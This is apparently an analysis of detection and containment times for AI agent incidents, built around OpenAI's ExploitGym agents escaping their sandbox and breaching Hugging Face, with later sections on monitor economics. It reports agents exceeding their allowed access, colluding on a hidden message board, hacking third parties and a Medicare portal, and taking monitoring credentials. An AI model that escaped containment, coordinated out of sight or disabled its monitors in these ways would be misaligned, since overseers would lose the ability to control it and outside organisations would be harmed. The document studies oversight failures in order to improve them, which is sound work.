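In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They targeted Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold answers to the test. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents, which worked in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments)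 but exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can measure time-to-detect for a real fault in several ways.

### Ten weeks of signals

The table uses the report's dates, with times in UTC. The "package service" is the one the agents escaped through.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
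|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the board, inside the package service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this date, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Gained administrator access to the package service | |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
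| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | After another alert, staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's own data |
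| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI recognised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone point out that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

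OpenAI's three alerts all came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The last fired at about five in the morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. This timing doesn't prove that thin weekend staffing slowed the response, but agents keep working at weekends, and a fleet's owner should check who would answer an alert at that hour.

### Measuring the delay

These dates give several different times-to-detect:

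| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | An internal team notices, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| Administrator access, 26 June 20:15 | Network-scan alert, 27 June | 4 to 28 hours |
| Administrator access, 26 June 20:15 | Security incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | 9 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July 00:06 | Alert, 19 July 12:03 | 11.5 days |
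| First data taken from a Hugging Face server, 11 July 04:38 | Alert, 19 July 12:03 | 8.3 days |
| First data taken from a Hugging Face server, 11 July 04:38 | OpenAI recognises the link, 20 July | About 9 days |

The second row is a range because OpenAI gives the date of the June alert but not the hour. Detection was fairly quick if measured up to the alert. A dashboard with only that figure would have shown a success, even though the agents kept their access for another eight days.

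The 11.5 days from 8 to 19 July is the best single figure for how long it took to detect the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach, but it overstates how well the monitoring worked. The 19 July alert came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which according to OpenAI played no part in the breach. OpenAI connected the alert to the breach only because its staff followed up. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its records, so it might eventually have traced the attack itself.

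Time-to-contain also depends on which endpoint is used. Staff began stopping runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the experimental model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another copy that was little used. Measured to 29 July, containment took ten days.

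### Where the time went

The agents first accessed the internet through the package service on 26 May, and OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face link about 55 days later, on 20 July.

| Period | Length | State of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | One internal team had seen the behaviour |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | On-call staff had investigated an alert and let the run continue |
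| 5 to 8 July | 2 days | Staff had repaired the package service and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 to 19 July | 11.5 days | OpenAI's table of key events lists no alert |
| 19 to 20 July | About 1 day | Staff were investigating and stopping runs |

For about 40 of those days, agents could still use the package service even though somebody at OpenAI had seen them misusing it. The sensors appear to have failed for 11.5 days. Slow recognition and decisions therefore caused more of the delay than slow sensing did.

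This count is somewhat harsh on OpenAI because the agents seen in May were doing different work, and OpenAI has found no evidence that their use of Hugging Face accounts was connected with the July breach. Stopping those agents might not have prevented the breach. The June alert is stronger evidence of a missed chance because it concerned the same evaluation and service as the breach, two weeks earlier.

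It's understandable that the on-call staff let the run continue, because a test of hacking skill produces traffic that looks like hacking. A baseline for that type of task would also have contained network scans. More importantly, the agents were attacking a shared service outside their assigned task. A rule listing the systems they were allowed to attack would have made this clear, whereas a comparison with normal behaviour could easily have missed it.

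On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board, but when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and revoked the agents' credentials, but the agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They had a new message board running 16 hours after that.

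The type of incident may also have caused confusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies (ones their developers didn't intend) to solve hard tasks. A security engineer who receives such an alert will look for an intruder and may relax on finding that the traffic comes from the company's own test, but the same discovery would make someone who studies model behaviour more worried.

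OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap in coverage, because it had concentrated on coding and not on research runs like these. In March, its reviewer models were already reading almost all of its internal coding traffic.

### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had less time to notice the attack and stopped it more quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The company's monitoring uses a language model to separate security signals from noise, and a correlation among several signals revealed the attack.

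skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which puts the agents inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July. This agrees well with OpenAI's record, since 57.6 hours separate that action from the first data taken on 11 July.

The date when Hugging Face first detected the attack is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on about 11 July, within a day of the first theft. If the week starts on Monday, "earlier this week" literally means 13 July or later, at least 43 hours after the attack began. The dates may differ because a monitor raised a signal on Saturday and a person recognised its importance on Monday,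 but that's a guess.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that alert priority was part of the problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several layers of monitoring produced signals, but the alerts did not reach a critical level. One change Hugging Face announced is that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions occurred on the Saturday and Sunday.

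Hugging Face also lost some time after detection. Its staff wanted to analyse the attack records with language models, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. They say it would usually take days. A team that expects to use a language model in an investigation should test it on old attack records beforehand.

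### Why published dates differ

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 on 9 July because it also includes the agents' earlier actions elsewhere. Greenblatt gives 7–13 July, the period OpenAI set for the outside investigation. All three can be right, but times-to-detect calculated from their start dates would differ by up to four days.

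Some differences probably reflect errors or later corrections. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises an OpenAI conference talk that dated the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its figure for the length of the attack after publishing its timeline.

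OpenAI's later report shows that its security team detected a different attack from the one on Hugging Face, then connected the two with Hugging Face's help. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, said the team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026), which could be read to mean that it had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Medicare and Anthropic cases

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach found a case that had gone unnoticed for longer. An agent in training was assigned to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When it couldn't find the figure in published statistics, it gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found no evidence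 of access to anyone's medical records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI found it about 58 days later, in mid-August. About 26 days after that, on 10 September, it notified the Australian government through a publicly listed email address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra as well.

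Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach of the agency's portal might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another case within 48 hours. The review of old records is still finding incidents. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* put the number of notified organisations in the dozens on 25 September, and by the October hearing it had passed 100.

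Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest case therefore happened between 91 and 120 days before its disclosure. That is the upper limit on time-to-detect for that case, but detection could have been much faster, since a company may know about an incident for weeks before announcing it.

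The new monitoring hasn't ended these escapes. thezvi's *What Also Happened* notes another on 20 September, by OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. OpenAI has since paused training and evaluation involving tools for its most capable models until it is confident in additional safeguards.

### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI has extended its reviewer models to training and evaluation runs, where they examine agents' written reasoning and actions. It has also set rules for what happens after a reviewer flags something:

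- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI describes this as a goal.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. That person can end the experiment.
- If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a system that will stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

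If people meet both 30-minute targets, at most an hour passes between a flag and a pause. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes staff could have worked out by then which runs to stop. OpenAI is therefore also building a tool that can halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task.

In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new pause rule, a run continues after an alert only if someone can show that the alert was false, so it stays paused while people are unsure.

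Even so, the rule might not have changed the June decision. The staff knew where the scan came from, and they could have called the alert a false positive because ExploitGym is supposed to involve hacking. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. With such a list, staff could dismiss an alert as false only if the behaviour hadn't happened, even if the alert came from OpenAI's own test.

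OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The new protocol will name the teams that must respond and specify who may pause work, who isolates systems and who approves a restart.

### Routing alerts in an ordinary fleet

Few organisations run hacking tests, but most fleets need the same decisions made in advance. An alert needs an owner, a deadline and a default action in case nobody can explain it in time. For the invented fleet, the rules might look like this:

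| Alert | Who receives it | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair costs 17% more than usual | The code-repair team | Next working day | Work continues |
| A run reaches its hard limit | The team that owns the agent | Next working day | The run stays stopped |
| Invoice agents stop escalating doubtful invoices | The invoice team's on-call engineer | 30 minutes | The dispatcher holds all payments |
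| An agent uses a decoy key | The security engineer on call and the agent's team | 30 minutes | The harness pauses the task type at once and revokes its keys |

The action in the last row happens without waiting for a person because no healthy run should use a decoy key. The first row doesn't involve paging anyone because a day's delay costs only about $210, and a pause could easily cost more in unfinished repairs.

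False alarms waste little working time if each one pauses only a small part of the fleet. Suppose a fleet with 60 task types has eight false alarms a day, and each pauses one task type for an hour. The fleet loses 8 of its 1,440 task-type hours, or about 0.6%. If each alarm paused the whole fleet, and the pauses didn't overlap, the fleet would lose a third of the day. Eight pages a day is still too many for whoever is on call, so the team should save pages for alerts about money, permissions and irreversible actions.

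A page also needs a second recipient. If the first person and the backup each answer within ten minutes 80% of the time, about 4% of pages will still have no answer after 20 minutes. The true share is probably higher, because both people tend to sleep at the same hours. The default action covers the pages that neither person has answered by then.

A runbook is a set of written instructions for responding to a particular type of alert. For the invoice alert, it might read:

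1. Check the list of planned changes, and read ten recent runs in which the agent approved a doubtful invoice.
2. Search for earlier alerts about the same agent or the services it uses. A second unexplained alert within 60 days goes to a more senior person.
3. If the evidence doesn't explain the alert within 30 minutes, hold payments and restore the old version. "It's probably month-end" isn't evidence unless earlier month-ends show the same fall.
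4. Write down what the agents did, what remains unexplained and who else needs to know.
5. Restart only when a named person has read that note and agreed.

Step 2 would have mattered at OpenAI because the 5 July failure was the third sign of trouble with the package service in 40 days. With steps 4 and 5, whoever decided to resume the evaluations on 7 July would have seen the message board.

At OpenAI in June, the alert came within about a day, but the delay afterwards lasted eight days, so a faster detector would have saved very little time. A runbook would help much less in the earlier invoice example, where the 30-minute rule would have saved the team only 90 minutes out of 32 hours.

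The stop control has to work even if the agents have broken into other systems. The agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which in another incident could have let them stop the tool from detecting what they did. A team should use systems the agents can't reach to store the credentials for monitoring and stopping runs. It also needs a complete list of where each model is running, so that it doesn't report that everything is off and then find another copy six days later. The team can test all this during its seeded-fault programme by letting some seeded alerts lead to a real pause and measuring the time until the last affected run stops.

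Some incidents also affect people outside the organisation, such as a supplier who didn't get paid or a company whose website an agent broke into. The runbook should name the person who will notify them and set a deadline that doesn't depend on finishing the investigation. It should also give a contact who will read the message, since a notice sent to a general mailbox may go unread for a long time.

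## Showing what monitoring is worth

Earlier detection has a price, so a team needs to know how much harm it prevents. For a fault that loses money at a steady rate, the total depends on how long the fault lasts:

harm = loss rate × (time-to-detect + time-to-contain)

Suppose a loop wastes $50 an hour, goes unnoticed for 30 hours and takes another hour to stop. The loop costs $1,550. If a monitor detects it after two hours and stopping it still takes an hour, the loop costs $150. Earlier detection saves $1,400, which is $50 for each of the 28 hours gained.

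Saving an hour after the alert is worth as much as saving an hour before it, so the team should shorten whichever delay is easier to shorten. The calculation also assumes that earlier alerts lead to earlier action, which isn't true if, for example, nobody reads a 03:00 alert until 09:00.

### When harm isn't steady

Many faults don't cost money at a constant rate. The next table compares faults that last 30 hours with faults that last two hours. T is the total duration in hours.

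| How the harm builds up | Harm after T hours | 30 hours | 2 hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, at $50 an hour | 50 × T | $1,500 | $100 | $1,400 |
| At a rate that starts at zero and rises by $4 an hour every hour | 2 × T² | $1,800 | $8 | $1,792 |
| All at once, as a $1,500 payment in hour 12 | $1,500 from hour 12 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| All at once, as a $1,500 payment in the first hour | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
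| Steadily, up to a cap of $200 | 50 × T, at most $200 | $200 | $100 | $100 |

When harm per hour grows with time, most of the benefit comes from shortening the longest delays. In the second row, cutting the duration from 30 hours to 29 saves $118, while cutting it from two hours to one saves $6. The average duration is therefore a poor guide to harm. If every fault lasts ten hours, the average harm is $200. If half last one hour and half last 19, the average duration is still ten hours, but the average harm is $362.

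When a fault does all its harm at once, monitoring helps only if the fault is stopped before that moment. If a payment leaves in hour 12, cutting the fault's duration from 30 hours to 13 saves nothing, but cutting it to 11 saves all $1,500. A team facing such faults should track the share it stops before the payment run. If the payment leaves in the first hour, the team needs a rule that blocks it, because even a good detector will be too late.

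### One invented case

Suppose four loops a month each waste $50 an hour, and staff can stop a loop within minutes of finding it. Billing data reveals the loops after 30 hours, while a new monitor reveals them after two. The 30-hour figure is realistic, since *Managing Cloud Cost Anomalies*, a guide from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage cloud spending, says detection from billing data can lag by up to 36 hours.

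| Item | Calculation | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the monitor | 4 × $50 × 30 hours | $6,000 |
| Loss with the monitor | 4 × $50 × 2 hours | $400 |
| Saving | | $5,600 |
| False alarms | 30 alarms × half an hour × $80 an hour | −$1,200 |
| Running cost | | −$700 |
| Net value | | $3,700 |

The general formula is:

net value = faults × share the monitor finds first × harm avoided per fault − cost of false alarms − running cost

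This leaves out the cost of building the monitor. If an engineer spends four weeks on it at $80 an hour, that's $12,800, and the monitor takes about three and a half months to pay for itself.

The false-alarm cost depends heavily on the threshold. At a CUSUM threshold of 7, the invented organisation's 300 streams produce about thirty false alarms a month. At a threshold of 5, they produce nearly eight a day, which would cost about $9,600 a month. Instant detection of every loop would save only $6,000, so the monitor would lose money however fast it was. At a threshold of 9, false alarms cost about $170 a month. Even if this delayed every detection by four hours compared with a threshold of 7, the team would lose $800 from the delay and save about $1,030 on false alarms.

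### What a hard limit leaves for the monitor

Now suppose the harness stops any run that has spent $200, even if nobody looks at the bill. A loop reaches that limit after four hours. The monitor stops the loop at $100, so it now saves only $100 per loop, or $400 a month. Since the monitor costs $1,900 a month, it loses $1,500 a month on these faults.

The limit alone would have saved $5,200 a month, and the monitor alone $5,600. Those figures add up to $10,800, but the loops cost only $6,000, so two teams could claim credit for the same money. It makes sense to put the limit in first, because it is cheap, and credit the monitor only with the further savings it brings.

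The limit has to end the fault as well as the run. If the dispatcher automatically restarts every stopped task, each new run can waste another $200, and the monitor regains most of its value.

Otherwise, the monitor's value has to come from detecting faults that the limit can't stop. For example, a new version might cost $6 a run instead of $2, adding $4,000 a day without reaching any limit. Detecting it 28 hours sooner saves about $4,670. If such a fault occurs once every three months, earlier detection saves an average of about $1,560 a month.

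Another example is the invoice agent that stops passing doubtful invoices to a clerk. Say the wrong payments cost $500 a day, and the monitor reveals the fault after one day, while suppliers' complaints would reveal it after 30. Catching it 29 days earlier saves $14,500. At one such fault a year, that adds about $1,210 a month to the savings.

With all three kinds of fault, the monitor is worth roughly $1,260 a month, provided its running cost already covers the extra detectors. But most of that comes from faults that happen a few times a year at most. If the invoice fault occurs at random, once a year on average, more than one year in three will pass without it, and in those years the monitor will roughly break even. A single year's accounts can therefore make a sensible purchase look like a waste of money, or the reverse.

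A monitor saves no money on a fault that is over before the monitor detects it. The accounting agent that Mandiant described spent about $50,000 in less than an hour, so a detector that needs two hours would have saved none of it.

### How often is the monitor first?

So far we have credited the monitor with catching every fault, but it saves nothing on a fault that a person notices first. The best evidence on this comes from cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, comparing services built on generative AI, such as Azure OpenAI, with the company's other cloud services.

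| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitor-detected incidents | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the high human share. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users often had to report bad answers, since a service can return nonsense without an error or delay.

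If people found 38.3% of the loops before the monitor did, the saving in the original case would fall from $5,600 to about $3,460, and the net value from $3,700 to about $1,560.

These figures may not apply to fleets of agents. The incidents happened in services that host models, not in agents, and the data is more than two and a half years old. For agents, the published evidence is mostly single cases. In one that OpenAI describes, the UK AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered on 28 July that the model had used real outside services without permission. Security monitoring had picked up an unusual data transfer. A team will have to work out its own share from its incident records.

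### What would have happened without it

The 30 hours is the most uncertain number in the invented case. Once the monitor has found a fault, nobody can observe how long it would have lasted without the monitor.

FinOps Foundation's *Measuring Anomaly-Detected Cost Avoidance Playbook* assumes how many days an anomaly would probably have gone unnoticed and multiplies that number by the daily excess cost. In the playbook's example, a service cost $450 in a day, $200 above the top of its normal range. The organisation checks costs weekly, so the playbook assumes 5 to 10 days and arrives at $1,000 to $2,000 of avoided cost. It acknowledges that the assumed number of days is the biggest variable, and recommends that managers approve it and review it every quarter.

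That range looks generous. If faults begin at random and someone checks every seven days, the average wait is 3.5 days. Two days of delay in the data would bring it to 5.5, and ten days would usually mean the first check had missed the fault. The formula also works only if the excess is a daily figure. An anomaly that cost $200 a day for three days has a total excess of $600, and multiplying that by 5 to 10 would triple the answer. The team should also subtract the days the fault lasted, because it still paid for those.

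The guide to cost anomalies gives typical delays for organisations at different stages, from monthly checks to less than 12 hours. Putting these into the invented case, without the hard limit, shows how much depends on the choice:

| How staff would otherwise find the loop | Delay | Monitor's monthly net value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly real-time cost reports | 12 hours | $100 |
| Billing data, as in the original case | 30 hours | $3,700 |
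| Reports two to three days old | 60 hours | $9,700 |
| A monthly review | 15 days on average | $69,700 |

Monitor vendors will prefer the last row. The break-even delay is 11.5 hours, and agreeing that staff would have taken longer is often easier than agreeing on an exact delay.

A team can also try to measure the delay, most simply by comparing detection times before and after it installs the monitor. Davidovič showed that average durations are usually a poor guide to improvement, but the change here, from 30 hours to two, is a factor of 15. With the log spread of 1.25 used earlier for incident durations, about five faults before installation and five after would usually be enough to show a change that large.

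Estimating the size of the gain takes more data. When *Measuring Incident Duration* simulated a true halving with 100 incidents in each group, the measured reduction ranged from 7% to 74%, with half of the results between 44% and 56%. As with new agent versions, a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed. If the team replaced its agents' model in the same month, the loops themselves may have become easier to notice.

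Switching the monitor on for some teams first removes much of that problem, as a canary release does. The organisation should choose those teams at random, because volunteers are probably more careful than average and might have found their faults quickly anyway. The two groups can still affect each other, for example when an alert in one team leads an engineer to warn another about a shared tool. With only four loops a month across both groups, it takes about two and a half months to collect even five in each.

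A team can answer the question more directly with seeded faults. It introduces a harmless fault and lets the monitor record its alert, but withholds the alert from the responders. It then records when they find the fault by other means. Each fault gives two detection times, one for the monitor and one for the organisation without it.

Running ten real loops for 30 hours each at $50 an hour would waste $15,000. Loops at $5 an hour would waste less but be harder to see in the bill, which would exaggerate the monitor's advantage. With the finance department's agreement, the team could instead add invented charges to the cost reports that staff read, and remove them afterwards. One person outside the response team should see all the withheld alerts and be able to end the test.

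In a better version, the team decides at random which alerts about seeded faults reach the responders, and measures the time until someone stops each fault. This time includes the responders' own delay. If people ignore the alerts, faults will last about as long with them as without them, and the monitor's measured value will correctly be near zero. This test is probably the most convincing evidence a team can produce for itself, though it covers only the kinds of fault the team thought to seed.

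Replaying a past incident through the new monitor takes less effort than any of these. It shows how much earlier or later the monitor would have raised an alert than the incident was actually detected, but not whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

### OpenAI's claim about its newer monitor

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that the reviewer models the company had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face in July. If the breach began with the first theft of data, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July. The alert that started the investigation came at 12:03 on 19 July, so the claimed gain is at least nine days.

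Some evidence supports this. OpenAI ran its reviewers on records of the incident and found that the reviewers were very effective at flagging the related activity. The agents were also fairly open in their written reasoning, and one described what was happening as "clearly infrastructure hacking", so a capable model reading the records would probably have noticed something wrong. In separate preliminary experiments, a different system that reviews risky tool calls before an agent makes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

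However, OpenAI is judging its own monitor, and it doesn't report its method, the number of runs or the exact time of the page. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal because the agents were taking a hacking test. A reviewer that pages someone whenever it reads about hacking would have caught the incident, but it would also have paged staff throughout every healthy run. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI reported how many pages the same settings would produce in an ordinary week of these tests.

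Hindsight may also have helped the monitor. OpenAI says that, for its review of past runs, it improved the monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". It doesn't say whether the deployed monitor in its claim includes those improvements. If so, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident it had used to tune it.

The claim also mixes two changes, because OpenAI's reviewers weren't running on these tests at all in July. The gain could come from a better monitor or just from switching one on. Replaying the version from early July would separate the two. If that version would also have paged someone by 10 July, most of the value came from wider coverage, which other organisations can copy.

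Gaps in the records limit any replay of this incident. METR (2026), which tests AI models and took part in the outside investigation, had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. The volume of material forced METR to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after an alert about the same test. If they would have acted on half of such pages, the monitor's value is half of the harm that acting would have avoided. The claim is quite believable about what the monitor can detect, but it is weaker evidence that the breach wouldn't have happened.

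### How a team can flatter its own figures

Once budgets or bonuses depend on time-to-detect, people have reasons to improve the figure without improving the monitoring. De Vesine and Luck warn that simple incident metrics produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives". Rootly, which sells incident-response software, says that if a company sets a target for how quickly engineers acknowledge alerts, they will acknowledge them quickly whether or not they go on to deal with them.

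Seeding easy faults is perhaps the hardest trick to spot. In the invented seeding programme, replacing the 30 plausible wrong figures with 30 more repeated tool calls would raise the share found from 69% to about 87%. Someone outside the monitoring team should therefore choose the mix of faults and keep it the same each quarter unless there is a written reason to change it.

A late onset date makes detection look faster. In the invoice example, starting the clock at the first harm instead of the first faulty action cuts the time-to-detect from about 30 hours to five. Savings are harder to distort this way. For a steady loss, the saving depends on the gap between the times-to-detect with and without the monitor, and moving the onset by 25 hours shortens both equally. That is a good reason to report hours gained as well as time-to-detect. The weak point of the saving is that the delay without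 the monitor has to be assumed.

A team can also loosen the alert threshold so that the monitor fires sooner and more often. The extra false alarms cost money and so reduce the calculated net value, but only if the team uses the same settings to measure detection time and to count false alarms. It could instead loosen the threshold for the week of the seeded test and count false alarms in a normal week. Storing the settings with every result makes this easy to check.

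Leaving out undetected faults is the simplest way to inflate a monitor's results, and people may do it without meaning to. It hides lost savings as well as slow detection. If the monitor never finds one of the four monthly loops, the saving falls from $5,600 to $4,200, because that loop runs until it shows up in the billing data.

Recording one long fault as several short ones has a similar effect. The FinOps Foundation gives the example of a fault that adds $500 a day for 30 days. If the system opens a new record each day, nobody sees the $15,000 total, and each day's excess may look too small to investigate. The records would also show 30 anomalies, each detected within a day, when the team had left one fault running for a month. Teams should record time-to-detect and harm once per fault.

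### Figures to report together

Most of these tricks improve one figure and make another worse, so it helps to publish them side by side. Microsoft's guidance on cloud costs suggests tracking the number of anomalies, their total cost, the time to detect and resolve them, and the numbers of false positives and false negatives. For a fleet, the team should add the seeded results and the assumption about what would have happened otherwise. A quarterly report for the invented fleet, with the $200 limit in place, might look like this:

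| Figure | Example for one quarter |
|---|---|
| Share of runs the monitor covers | 97% |
| Seeded faults found within 24 hours | 103 of 150, including 2 of 30 plausible wrong figures |
| Time-to-detect for all 150, from the first faulty action | Half within 4 hours; 47 not found in 24 hours |
| Real faults | 12 loops and 1 expensive new version; the monitor found 11 of the 13 first, and people found 2 loops |
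| Time-to-contain | Median 20 minutes, longest 6 hours |
| False alarms at the same settings | 90, taking 45 hours of work |
| Running cost | $2,100 |
| Net value | About zero if staff would otherwise have taken 30 hours; −$3,000 at 12 hours, +$5,000 at 60 hours |

The net value comes from ten loops at $100 each and one expensive version at $4,670, minus the running cost and $3,600 for false alarms. This quarter alone isn't a good reason to cancel the monitor, since the invoice fault didn't occur in it. The table shows that false alarms are the largest cost. Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 would cut that cost from $3,600 to about $520 a quarter but make detection somewhat slower.
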